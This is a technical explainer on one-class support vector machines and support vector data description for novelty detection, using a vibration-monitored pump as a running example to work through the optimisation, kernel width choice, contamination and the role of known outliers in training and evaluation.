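# One-class support vector boundaries for novelty detection and the role of known outliers in training them

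## What is a one-class support vector boundary, and what is it for?

A one-class support vector boundary is a surface that a machine-learning algorithm fits around examples of normal data, meaning inputs a system should be able to handle. New inputs that fall inside the surface are treated as normal, and those outside it are flagged. Two closely related algorithms fit such boundaries, the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) and support vector data description (SVDD), both introduced in 1999. They suit settings with plenty of normal examples and few or none of anything else. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (Hussein and Anwar, 2025) lists currency validation, machine failure detection, medical diagnosis and user verification among the applications. In a safety-critical system, the boundary can serve as a runtime monitor, a component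 that checks each input to the deployed system and can reject it or trigger a fallback.

### A pump with no record of failure

In a year, a plant with a vibration sensor on a pump might collect fifty thousand records of the pump running well and none of it failing. Collecting failure records on purpose is impractical because, as Tax observed in the thesis *One-class classification* (2001), someone would have to destroy the machine in every possible way. Real cases are similar. *Novelty detection methods for online health monitoring* deals with turbopumps in liquid-propellant rocket engines, for which fault samples are lacking. In *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures* (2026), the one-class SVM learns only from a marine diesel engine's healthy records.

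An ordinary two-class classifier does not fit this situation because it learns the boundary between two groups of labelled examples, so it needs examples of both. If it is trained on only one group, it will put every input into that group, as Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues note in *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (2024).

A few recorded failures are of limited help, because a classifier trained on them can miss other kinds of failure. Suppose the plant has three records of a worn bearing. The classifier will learn a boundary between healthy running and worn bearings, but a cracked impeller resembles neither and could fall on either side. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, give the example of a classifier that sorts fruit from vegetables and has to label a cat as one or the other. Low confidence can't be relied on to reveal the mistake, because neural networks,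 Tax warned, tend to return high-confidence outputs for objects far from anything in the training set.

A one-class boundary avoids the forced choice because it separates records that resemble the training data from all others, wherever those others lie. But it measures only resemblance. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, built a related kernel-based description of the conditions in which an aircraft collision-avoidance system should work. They point out that such a region includes unsafe conditions present in the recorded data and excludes valid conditions missing from the data. Similarly, if the pump ran slightly misaligned all year, the boundary would treat that misalignment as normal.

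### Novelty detection and its two errors

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that turn up in use and are of a kind absent from the normal data. These are called novel or out-of-distribution inputs. Hussein and Anwar treat novelty detection, anomaly detection, outlier detection and one-class classification as interchangeable terms. Hayashi and colleagues keep one-class classification separate because it refers to a way of learning (from one class), while the other terms refer to something to detect.

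A novelty detector's false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of novel inputs it accepts. Statisticians call false alarms Type I errors and misses Type II errors. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are easy to misread in this field because Tax's thesis, and Khan and Madden following it, treat the normal class as the positive one. In their tables, a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts, whereas an alarm engineer would use the term for a false alarm.

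It is easy to bring either the false alarm rate or the miss rate to zero if the other is ignored. A boundary that encloses every conceivable reading never raises a false alarm but misses every fault, and one that encloses nothing catches every fault but also flags every normal reading. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* (2025) describes the usual compromise as holding the false alarm rate to a small value while also keeping the miss rate small on outliers that nobody has specified in advance. How small the false alarm rate needs to be depends on how often the monitor runs. At one reading a minute, a rate of 1 per cent means about fourteen false alarms a day.

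An engineer can measure the false alarm rate by setting some normal records aside, fitting the boundary to the rest and counting how many of the withheld records fall outside it. The marine diesel study used 75 per cent of its healthy records for fitting and 25 per cent for testing. According to Tax, the miss rate, or the share of outliers the boundary accepts, is impossible to estimate without examples of outliers or an estimate of how they are distributed. Most of the disagreement about known outliers (examples labelled "not normal" that are available before deployment) stems from this difference between the two rates.

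### Feature spaces, kernels and support vectors

The algorithm receives each record as a list of numbers. For the pump, these might be the strengths of the vibration at twenty frequencies, which makes each record a point in a twenty-dimensional input space. Similar records lie near each other, and the normal records form a cloud that is rarely round. It may be shaped like a banana, or it may consist of two clumps, one for each running speed. A sphere around both clumps would also enclose the empty space between them.

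Support vector methods get round this by mapping every point into a feature space, usually one with many more dimensions, and fitting a simple shape there, either a sphere or a flat plane. In the original input space, that shape becomes a curved boundary, which can follow a banana-shaped cluster or split into two separate regions. The algorithm needs only a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs by returning the inner product of their images in the feature space, so it never has to compute the images themselves.

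The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²),

which equals 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number s is the kernel width, the distance over which two inputs count as similar. Take two readings one unit apart. With s = 2 their similarity is 0.78. With s = 0.5 it is 0.02, and for the purposes of the fit the two readings have almost nothing to do with each other. Small widths therefore give tight, irregular boundaries that cling to individual records, and large widths give smooth, roomy ones. According to scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the guide to these methods in a widely used software library, no exact formula or algorithm exists for setting the width.

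Support vectors are the training points that determine the boundary. Fitting assigns a weight to each training point, and at moderate settings most of the weights are zero. The support vectors are the points with non-zero weights, and they lie on the boundary or outside it. To check a new reading with a Gaussian kernel, the monitor computes its similarity to each support vector, multiplies each similarity by that vector's weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It doesn't need the other training records. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) describes the support vectors as the most abnormal samples in the training set. For the pump, these might be readings from cold starts, the hottest afternoons and the day somebody knocked the sensor. An unnoticed fault in the records would probably be among them too.

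### Where the two algorithms came from

In 1963, before either algorithm existed, Vapnik and Lerner proposed characterising a set of unlabelled points by separating it from the origin with a plane. Their method could draw only flat boundaries in input space and could not leave out stray points. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues revived the approach in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (1999) and suggested that these two limitations may explain why work on it had stopped for more than three decades.

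In *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, presented in Bruges in April 1999, Tax and Duin described a method that finds the smallest sphere around all or most of the normal data. They gave a fuller account in a journal article, *Support Vector Data Description* (2004). A few months after the Bruges paper, Schölkopf and colleagues introduced the one-class SVM, which uses a hyperplane (a flat surface in a space of any dimension) instead of a sphere. It places the hyperplane between the data and the origin of the feature space, as far from the origin as possible while leaving most of the data on the far side. Their longer treatment is *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001). With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give equivalent boundaries, as Schölkopf and colleagues noted in their first paper.

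Neither of the 1999 algorithms takes labelled outliers as input. Tax and Duin assumed a training set drawn from the target class, which means someone has already judged its examples to belong to that class. Schölkopf and colleagues described their method as an extension of the support vector algorithm to unlabelled data, which may contain anything.

### Four kinds of training set

"Training with outliers" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them. For the pump, the possibilities are these:

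| Training set | What the plant has on file |
|---|---|
| Clean normal data | Records that an engineer has checked and found healthy |
| Normal data with contamination | Records that everyone presumes healthy, a few of them from a fault that nobody noticed |
| Normal data plus known outliers | Healthy records, and a separate file of records with the label "fault" |
| Normal data plus an unlabelled sample from operation | Healthy records, and a separate file of recent records that nobody has examined |

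scikit-learn reserves the term "novelty detection" for clean training data and uses "outlier detection" where the data contain contamination. Its guide describes the one-class SVM as sensitive to outliers and not very good at outlier detection, unless the user carefully tunes ν (nu), the setting that caps the fraction of training points left outside the boundary. An older version of the scikit-learn guide was blunter: strictly speaking the one-class SVM is a novelty-detection method, and its training set should contain no outliers because it may fit them.

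The algorithm treats a fault record without a label as normal, so it tends to draw the boundary to include it. The harm depends on how such records are distributed. The algorithm can leave a few scattered ones outside the boundary, but a week of records from a failing bearing forms a dense cluster, which looks just like normal operation at a second running speed.

The warning is practical advice rather than a prohibition. Schölkopf and colleagues themselves ran their method on contaminated data to find atypical or mislabelled images. The data were handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, and specialists knew that some of the images were mislabelled or badly cut out. Most of the twenty images that the fitted function ranked as most abnormal were atypical or mislabelled.

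A known outlier has the opposite effect. Because it is labeled, the algorithm can push the boundary away from it instead of stretching the boundary to include it. Tax and Duin mention both cases in one sentence of their 2004 abstract, where they describe the method as robust against outliers in the training set and able to use negative examples to tighten the description. The outliers in that sentence are contamination, and the negative examples are known outliers. A reader who misses the difference could conclude that outliers in training are harmful, or that they are indispensable.

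Christensen and colleagues measured the tightening for their own kernel method, which is neither a one-class SVM nor SVDD. They removed a region from the collision-avoidance data and tested how often the fitted description wrongly accepted points from it. The description accepted 4.2 per cent of these points when trained without known outliers, and 0.55 per cent when trained with outliers from that region. This is a favourable case, because the test points and the known outliers came from the same region. As they acknowledge, the adjustment constrains the description only where someone has observed an outlier, so it gives no guarantee about unsafe regions that the outliers do not cover.

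Artificial outliers, generated at random around the normal data, represent an assumption about where outliers might lie rather than observed events, although Khan and Madden put them in the same category as poorly sampled real outliers. When no examples were available, Tax assumed that outliers were uniformly distributed, which means the miss rate can be estimated from the size of the accepted region. An assumed distribution of this sort is a reference distribution, and points drawn from it cannot replace data on real faults.

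An unlabelled sample from operation differs from contamination because the engineer keeps it separate from the records that somebody has vouched for, so an algorithm can compare the two. According to Khan and Madden, researchers on document classification have taken the most interest in this arrangement because, for example, it is easy to collect personal homepages but hard to collect a fair sample of everything else. They also report that this kind of learning is possible if the share of inputs belonging to the class of interest is known, which a small labelled set can supply.

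Hayashi and colleagues would not call this one-class classification, because the unlabelled file may contain other classes. They also exclude outlier exposure, which uses a different dataset as outliers. By their standard, the nine best algorithms on a popular one-class image benchmark did not qualify, because they relied on either outlier exposure or networks already trained on many classes. The term "one-class" in a paper's title is therefore weak evidence about what data was used in training.

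### The claim that training requires known outliers

People often claim that one-class support vector methods require known outliers in training. This could mean that the algorithm cannot produce a boundary from normal data alone, or that it can, but nobody can tune the boundary properly or trust it until some known outliers are available.

Fitting a one-class boundary and estimating its performance are separate steps, and a method might need outliers for one but not the other. Published statements that seem to contradict each other often concern different steps. The marine diesel study compares its own algorithm with the one-class SVM, which it describes as a good choice where labelled data are lacking because it needs only healthy data. Tax went further, claiming that only a method trained solely on normal data can solve the machine-monitoring problem. Khan and Madden write that estimating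 the performance of a one-class classifier requires a limited amount of outlier data.

Known outliers can also be used to choose settings, such as the kernel width. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) notes that many studies use negative samples this way while keeping them out of the core optimisation. A boundary produced like this is "trained on normal data alone" only if choosing the settings doesn't count as training. The kernel width matters because, as Tax explained, examples of one class support the boundary from one side only, which leaves it unclear how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction.

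If the algorithm cannot run without known outliers, the operators of the plant with the pump must wait for a breakdown before they can install this kind of monitor. If the lack of known outliers only makes the monitor harder to tune and trust, they can install one now and measure its false alarm rate from the records they already have, but they would still need to give the safety engineer some account of the miss rate.

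## How is the boundary fitted to normal data?

SVDD finds its sphere, and the one-class SVM finds its plane, by solving an optimisation problem. Both problems are short enough to solve by hand for a few records.

### The smallest sphere

Take n normal records x₁, …, xₙ and a map φ that sends each of them into the feature space. SVDD solves

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

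Here a is the centre of the sphere and R its radius. The slack variable ξᵢ is the amount by which record i's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and it is zero for every record inside. C is the weight on each unit of slack in the quantity being minimised. Without slack, the sphere would have to expand to include every stray record. Slack allows a record to stay outside when that adds less to the minimised quantity than enlarging the sphere would.

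It is hard to solve the problem in this form, because with a Gaussian kernel the centre has infinitely many coordinates. Tax gets round this in the standard way, by attaching a multiplier to each constraint: αᵢ ≥ 0 to the requirement that record i lie within the sphere, and γᵢ ≥ 0 to the requirement that ξᵢ not be negative. The result is the Lagrangian

L = R² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ(R² + ξᵢ − ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖²) − Σ γᵢξᵢ.

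At the solution its derivatives vanish, which gives three conditions:

- from R: Σ αᵢ = 1
- from a: a = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)
- from ξᵢ: αᵢ + γᵢ = C, and therefore 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

Putting these back into L removes R, a and the slack variables and leaves the dual problem, whose only unknowns are the n weights:

maximise Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

The map φ now appears only inside the kernel K. The expression is the variance of the mapped records when record i has weight αᵢ. Fitting SVDD therefore means dividing one unit of weight among the records, with at most C on any record, to make this variance as large as possible. The weight goes to extreme records, and the centre of the sphere is their weighted average.

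Records strictly inside the sphere have zero weight, and records outside it have weight C. Any record with a weight strictly between 0 and C lies exactly on the surface, so its distance from the centre gives R. The monitor flags a new input z if its squared distance from the centre exceeds R², that is, if

K(z, z) − 2 Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) > R².

In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin repaired gaps in the original derivation. The problem is not convex in R, so a local optimum may not be the global one. Treating R² as a single variable makes it convex. They also showed that the dual holds only for C above 1/n. Below that value it has no solution, because n weights of at most C each cannot add up to 1, and users of their software had run into this error. The primal problem still has a solution there, but it is useless because the radius is zero,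 the centre is the unweighted average of the training records, and the monitor flags everything that differs from that average. Every C above 1 gives the hard sphere, which leaves no training record outside.

### Five readings by hand

Suppose the pump's sensor returns a single number and the normal readings are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the linear kernel K(x, y) = xy, the feature space is the input space, so a sphere is an interval.

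The hard sphere has to reach from 0 to 10, so its centre is 5 and its radius is 5. The readings 0 and 10 each have a weight of 0.5.

Now set ν = 0.5. This corresponds to C = 1/(νn) = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, for reasons given below. No reading can carry more than 0.4, so the two extremes take 0.4 each and 0.2 is left over. Placing it on the reading 1 gives a spread of 40.2 − 4.2² = 22.56. Placing it on 3 gives only 20.64, and 2 falls in between. The weights are therefore 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.4, and the centre is

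0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.2.

The reading 1 has an intermediate weight, so it lies on the boundary and the radius is 3.2. The accepted region runs from 1 to 7.4. As a check, the original objective is 3.2² + 0.4 × (7.4 + 23.4) = 22.56, the same as the dual. For the hard sphere it would be 25.

This is a poor description of the data. It rejects 0, which has three neighbours close by, and accepts 7, which is three units from the nearest reading. The cap limits the stray reading's weight but not its distance. If the stray reading were 1,000 instead of 10, the centre would move to 400.2 and the region would run from 1 to 799.4. A Gaussian kernel limits this damage because no two images in its feature space are more than √2 apart.

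The same readings can also leave the radius undetermined, a problem that Chang and colleagues analysed. With ν = 0.4, the cap is 0.5, the two extreme readings each have a weight of 0.5, and no reading has an intermediate weight. The centre is 5, but any radius from 4 to 5 gives the same objective, 25. Their software uses the midpoint of the range for R², which gives a radius of about 4.53 here. Whether the monitor accepts the reading 0 therefore depends on how the software chooses the radius.

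### The plane, and what the origin stands for

The one-class SVM solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The vector w is perpendicular to the plane, and the offset ρ sets the plane's position. The distance from the origin to the plane is ρ/‖w‖, so the plane is farther away when w is shorter or ρ is larger. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which record i falls short of the plane. The penalty per unit of slack is 1/(νn), where ν is a number between 0 and 1.

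The same steps as before give w = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ), and the dual problem is

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to Σ αᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn).

The monitor accepts a record z if Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, z) ≥ ρ, where αᵢ is the weight of training record xᵢ and K is the kernel. Any training record whose weight is strictly between zero and the maximum lies on the plane, so ρ equals the weighted sum evaluated at that record.

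The double sum is the squared length of w, and w is a weighted average of the mapped records, so the solution is the weighted average closest to the origin. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) describes the geometry when slack is forbidden. The plane touches the convex hull of the mapped records (the smallest convex shape containing them all) at the hull's nearest point to the origin, and it is perpendicular to the line from the origin to that point.

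The origin serves as the second class, although it is not a data point. *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data* (2018) calls this the "problem of origin", because the method assumes in advance that abnormal inputs lie on the same side of the boundary as the origin. How reasonable this assumption is depends on the kernel.

With a linear kernel, the origin is the input zero. For the five readings and ν = 0.5, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on the readings 0, 1 and 2 give the smallest weighted average, so w = 0.8 and ρ = 1.6. The monitor therefore flags 0 and 1 and accepts every reading from 2 upwards, even 10,000. SVDD with the same kernel and ν accepted readings from 1 to 7.4.

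With a Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) is always 1, so every image has length 1 and no input maps to the origin. All kernel values are positive, so any two images make an angle of less than 90 degrees. Schölkopf and colleagues used these two facts to show that a plane can always separate Gaussian-mapped data from the origin. An input far from every training record has a similarity near zero to each of them, so the weighted sum of these similarities is also near zero, which is the value at the origin. The origin therefore represents a lack of resemblance to the training data, which is a much more sensible stand-in for "novel" than a reading of zero.

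### When the two methods agree

Suppose K(x, x) has the same value κ for every input. The first term of the SVDD dual is then κ Σ αᵢ, which equals κ for any allowed weights. This constant doesn't affect which weights are chosen, so maximising the SVDD expression is the same as minimising Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ), which is what the one-class SVM does. With C = 1/(νn), the constraints also match, so the two methods return the same weights.

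They also accept the same inputs. When K(z, z) = κ, the SVDD test rearranges to

Σ αᵢ K(z, xᵢ) ≥ ½(κ + ‖a‖² − R²),

and the right-hand side is ρ, because both methods place the records of intermediate weight exactly on the boundary.

The images all lie on the surface of one large sphere. A plane slices a cap off that surface, and a smaller sphere can cut out the same cap. Published formulas for the smaller sphere's radius differ, even for the same cap. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* gives √(2 − 2ρ) for a unit-length w, which is the distance from the top of the cap to its rim. The smallest sphere that encloses the cap has its centre inside the large sphere and a radius of √(1 − ρ²). For a plane at distance 0.8 from the origin, the two formulas give 0.63 and 0.60.

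The agreement holds for the Gaussian kernel and any other kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs. It fails for linear and polynomial kernels, as in the example with five readings. Tax restores it by rescaling every record to length 1, but the boundary then describes the rescaled data instead of the original readings.

### How kernel width changes the shape

Tax distinguishes three regimes for the Gaussian kernel. When the width s is around the largest distance between training records, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/s². Substituting this approximation into the dual gives the linear-kernel problem, up to a scale factor and a constant, so the boundary is nearly a sphere in input space. When s is smaller than the typical distance between nearest neighbours, the kernel is close to zero for any two different records. Every record then gets a weight of about 1/n, and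 the weighted sum becomes a Parzen density estimate with a separate bump at each record. When s is between these extremes, the weight is concentrated on records at the edge of the data, and the boundary follows the shape of the data.

The five readings pass through all three regimes. Solving the dual with ν = 0.5 throughout gives:

| Kernel width s | Weights on 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 | Accepted region | Is 7 accepted? |
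|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.4 | 1 to about 7.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.32, 0, 0, 0.32, 0.36 | 0 to 3, and the single value 10 | No |
| 0.5 | About 0.2 each | Five slivers, none wider than 0.05 | No |

At s = 20 the result is almost the same as with the linear kernel. At s = 2 the boundary splits into two parts, which exclude the empty stretch between 3 and 10 and include the reading 0 again. Most people would draw the same boundary by eye, except for the separate region around 10. If that reading came from an unnoticed fault, the monitor would now accept a repeat of the fault. At s = 0.5 the monitor accepts the five training readings and almost nothing else, so it would flag 0.5 and 1.5.

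All three boundaries come from the same five normal readings, and the optimisation gives no basis for choosing one kernel width over another. Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017) note in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection* that SVDD reports too many anomalies when the width is small and misses many when it is large. Both this paper and *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2016) propose ways to choose the width from the normal data.

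Polynomial kernels are more sensitive to how far records lie from the origin. When Tax fitted a banana-shaped cloud with polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 10, the records furthest from the origin dominated the solution at high degrees. The boundary then separated inputs mostly by their vector length and enclosed large areas with no data. Rescaling each feature to unit variance helped somewhat, but it can also magnify noise in features that barely vary.

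### The original experiments

Schölkopf and colleagues began with two-dimensional toy data, using a Gaussian kernel with a parameter c that corresponds to s². With ν = 0.5 and c = 0.5, a few stray points in one corner had almost no influence on the boundary, and 47 per cent of the training points lay outside it. Lowering ν to 0.1 cut that share to 3 per cent and made the stray points affect the boundary. Keeping ν at 0.5 and lowering c to 0.1 also made them affect it, because they counted as a meaningful group on the shorter length scale, the same effect as with the island at 10.

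Their main test on real data was a search for odd images among the postal digits. They fitted the boundary to the 2,007 images of the standard test set, each 16 by 16 pixels, with ν at 5 per cent and a kernel width common for ordinary classifiers on these data. To each image's pixel values they added ten numbers that encoded its digit label. Without the labels, a clear 3 mislabelled as an 8 would look normal. When they ranked the images by score, the most outlying image lay more than ten times as far below the threshold as the twentieth.

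With ν at 5 per cent, the fit could leave about 100 images outside the boundary, but the paper shows only the 20 with the most extreme scores. Most of those were odd, which is good evidence that extreme scores pick out strange records. The paper does not count the mislabelled images that the method accepted, so the experiment gives no miss rate. The experiment also ranks the same images that the boundary was fitted to, so it does not test how well the method judges new ones.

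Tax measured both errors on artificial data. In one experiment, Tax fitted SVDD to 50 points from a banana-shaped distribution, allowing none of them outside the boundary, and tested it on 250 fresh points from the same distribution, repeating this ten times. The boundary rejected every fresh point at the smallest widths and about 6 per cent at the largest. To measure the miss rate, Tax drew 1,000 artificial outliers uniformly from a block around the data. The false alarm rate could not fall below about 6 per cent in two dimensions or about 10 per cent in five. With only 50 points, it could not go lower because the boundary must rest on three to five of them, and each of those would have fallen outside the boundary if it had been left out of the fit.

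Tax then took four standard classification datasets (Iris flowers, glass fragments, sonar echoes and a set called imox), treated each class in turn as normal, and used the other classes as outliers for testing. SVDD with a Gaussian kernel, fitted to the normal class alone and tuned to reject 10 per cent of it, had errors from 4.7 per cent on one Iris class to 40.3 per cent on one sonar class. A two-class support vector classifier had an error of 11.5 per cent on that sonar class, though the comparison favours it because it had trained on examples of the outliers used in testing. Still, an error of 40 per cent suggests that fitting to normal data alone can leave the boundary far too loose or badly placed. The choice of kernel mattered at least as much. A third-degree polynomial did worse than the Gaussian kernel in ten of the thirteen tasks, and on one imox class its error was 67.2 per cent,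 compared with 6.8 per cent for the Gaussian.

The most relevant of these experiments for a plant engineer used a real submersible water pump on a test bed. Vibration sensors recorded the pump at several loads and speeds, and Tax turned the signals into 356 normal training records of 64 numbers each. The test records included a loose foundation, an imbalance and a bearing failure. Tax compared SVDD with three simpler one-class methods: a single Gaussian bell curve, a Parzen density estimate and a rule based on distances to nearest neighbours. With all 64 numbers, the four methods performed about equally well. Because the bell curve worked well, Tax thought the normal records formed one compact cluster, and a support vector boundary adds little for such data. After Tax compressed the records to five numbers each, a shortage of data began to hurt SVDD's performance at settings that accepted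 nearly all normal records. A plant would want those settings because they keep false alarms rare.

Current software also fits the boundary to normal data and introduces outliers afterwards. The scikit-learn example *One-class SVM with non-linear kernel (RBF)* fits a boundary to 200 normal points in two clusters, with ν = 0.1 and a kernel width s of about 3.2 (the library's setting is gamma = 1/s² = 0.1). The script then scores 40 new normal points and 20 random points from the surrounding square. It uses the random points only to count errors, so deleting them would not change the boundary.

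### The cost of fitting and of scoring

Both dual problems are convex quadratic programmes, so any local optimum is also global. Reliable solvers exist for this standard type of problem, but large datasets are difficult. Chu, Tsang and Kwok, in *Scaling up Support Vector Data Description by Using Core-Sets*, put the running time at the order of n³ for n records, so ten times as many records take about a thousand times as long. The kernel also has to supply a similarity for every pair of records. For the fifty thousand pump records, that is 2.5 billion similarities, which take up 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each if the solver stores them all.

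Several approximate methods get around this problem. Chu and colleagues used core-sets from computational geometry, small subsets whose enclosing sphere nearly encloses all the data. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) still identifies a quadratic step at the start of fitting as the bottleneck. One of its remedies is to compare every record with a random sample of m landmark records instead of with every other record. With 500 landmarks, the pump data needs 25 million similarities instead of 2.5 billion. *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees* replaces each record with a fixed-length list of sines and cosines whose inner products approximate the Gaussian kernel. The plane is then a list of numbers, which a small device can update one record at a time without storing earlier records.

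A more drastic way to save time is to skip the optimisation. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* scores an input by adding up its similarities to selected training records, all weighted equally, and compares this method with the standard one-class SVM on 27 datasets. The measure is the probability, in per cent, that a random normal input scores higher than a random outlier, so 50 is chance. With every training record in the sum, the results were usually within a few points of the standard method. With only the 200 records that looked most abnormal, they were often close too, but on one set of handwritten digits the figure fell from 99.0 to 40.2, which is worse than chance.

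Scoring a new reading takes much less computation than fitting the boundary. The double sum in the SVDD test does not involve the new input, so, as Chang and colleagues point out, the software can compute it once and store it. Each new reading then needs only one kernel evaluation per support vector. If the pump's boundary has 500 support vectors and each record holds twenty numbers, that comes to about ten thousand multiplications, a trivial load for a modern processor. However, *A New SVDD-Based Multivariate Non-parametric Process Capability Index* (2018) notes that at very small widths the number of support vectors approaches the number of training records. The monitor would then have to compare every reading with nearly all fifty thousand records.

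## Why does the boundary depend on a few training points?

The boundary depends only on training records with nonzero weight, and the optimality conditions determine which records those are.

### Inside, on the boundary, outside

At the SVDD solution, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. If dᵢ is the distance of record i from the centre, this means

αᵢ(R² + ξᵢ − dᵢ²) = 0 and γᵢξᵢ = 0,

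and the earlier condition αᵢ + γᵢ = C still applies. Together they sort the records by position. The last column shows the five pump readings with the linear kernel and ν = 0.5, where the region ran from 1 to 7.4.

| Position | Weight | Reason | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0 | R² is larger than dᵢ², so the bracket is positive and αᵢ must be zero | 2 and 3 |
| On the boundary | Usually between 0 and C | The bracket and ξᵢ are both zero, so both multipliers can be positive | 1 |
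| Outside | C | ξᵢ is positive, so γᵢ is zero and αᵢ equals C | 0 and 10 |

The one-class SVM sorts its records in the same way, with the far side of the plane as the inside.

The engineer chooses the data, the kernel and ν, and the optimisation determines the support vectors from these. With the same ν, the support vectors were 0, 1 and 10 for the linear kernel and 0, 3 and 10 for a Gaussian kernel of width 2.

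### How ν limits the numbers

Each weight is at most 1/(νn), and the weights add up to 1. If m records lie outside the boundary, each has the maximum weight, so their weights total m/(νn). This total cannot exceed 1, so m is at most νn.

No support vector can have a weight above 1/(νn), so it takes at least νn of them for the weights to total 1. Therefore ν is an upper limit on the fraction of training records outside the boundary and a lower limit on the fraction that are support vectors. For the five readings, νn is 2.5, so at most two readings can lie outside the boundary and at least three must be support vectors. The fit had exactly two readings outside and three support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that with a kernel such as the Gaussian, and data from a continuous distribution, both fractions approach ν as the number of records grows.

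The boundary therefore depends on few training points only when ν is small. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2026) kept scikit-learn's default settings, which set ν to 0.5, so at least half of the training records had to be support vectors. The file sizes are consistent with this, since a training set of 86,672 protein records took up 48.9 megabytes and the fitted model took up 25 megabytes.

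### Deleting a reading

The effect of single records is easiest to see in the hard form, which leaves no training points outside the boundary. For the five readings with the linear kernel, the hard region runs from 0 to 10. Deleting the reading at 2, or even those at 1, 2 and 3 together, doesn't change the region. Deleting only the reading at 10 shrinks it to 0 to 3.

Deleting any record with zero weight leaves the boundary unchanged, whatever the kernel. The old weights on the remaining records are still allowed, and no other weights can do better, because those would have been available before the deletion too.

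This argument assumes that C stays the same. In most software, the user sets ν instead, so the cap 1/(νn) rises when n falls. With only five readings and ν = 0.5, deleting the reading 2 raises the cap from 0.4 to 0.5 and moves the centre from 4.2 to 5, even though that reading has zero weight. With fifty thousand records, one deletion raises the cap by only one part in fifty thousand.

### Contamination, thin edges and subsampling

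If an unnoticed fault caused the reading of 10, this one record makes the hard boundary accept everything between 3 and 10, including values the sensor never returned.

A positive ν allows up to νn training records to fall outside the boundary, but these need not be the faulty ones. Suppose a bearing was failing for one week of the pump's year, and that week supplied about 960 of the 50,000 records. At ν = 0.01, at most 500 records can lie outside, so at least 460 records of the failing bearing must be accepted as normal. Raising ν to 0.02 would allow all 960 to lie outside, but other records might be excluded instead because the faulty ones form a dense cluster.

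The boundary's dependence on edge records also causes trouble when every record is healthy. If the coldest mornings of the year supplied only five records, those five determine the boundary's position in that direction. If an engineer saves time by fitting the boundary to a random tenth of the data, the chance that the sample misses all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Without them, the monitor would probably raise false alarms on the next very cold morning. Random subsampling has little effect on an average, but it can remove the records that determine an edge. The core-sets that Chu and colleagues used for large datasets avoid this because they come from a geometric method that repeatedly adds a point far from the current centre.

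Astronomers met both problems when they searched the catalogue of WISE, an infrared space telescope, for unusual objects. In *Automated novelty detection in the WISE survey with one-class support vector machines*, Solarz, Bilicki and colleagues (2017) fitted the boundary to objects that a second, optical survey had already identified from their spectra. WISE has lower resolution than that survey, so two neighbouring objects sometimes blend into one. One of the three measurements in each record compares an object's brightness in a small and a large circle, and blends tend to have extreme values. Only 2 per cent of the training objects had a value above 1, but the vast majority of a sample inspected by eye were blends. The team removed every object above 1, along with 3,360 objects below zero.

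Cleaning the training data also narrowed the search. Once the training data stopped at a value of 1, the boundary would automatically have flagged catalogue objects well beyond it, so Solarz and colleagues had to remove those objects from the search as well. They also cut off the bright end of the catalogue, where the training set contained almost only stars, because the method would otherwise have reported the bright stars as anomalies. After all the cuts, about 2.3 million training objects were used to define what counted as normal among 237 million others. For the pump, the equivalent would be to keep doubtful cold-start records out of training and give cold starts a separate rule, since the monitor could no longer be used to assess them.

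### A density estimate for comparison

In a Parzen density estimate, by contrast, every record counts equally. At a kernel width of 2, the two methods score the five readings as follows:

| Reading | Density estimate | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.45 | 0.356 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.59 | 0.369 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.356 |

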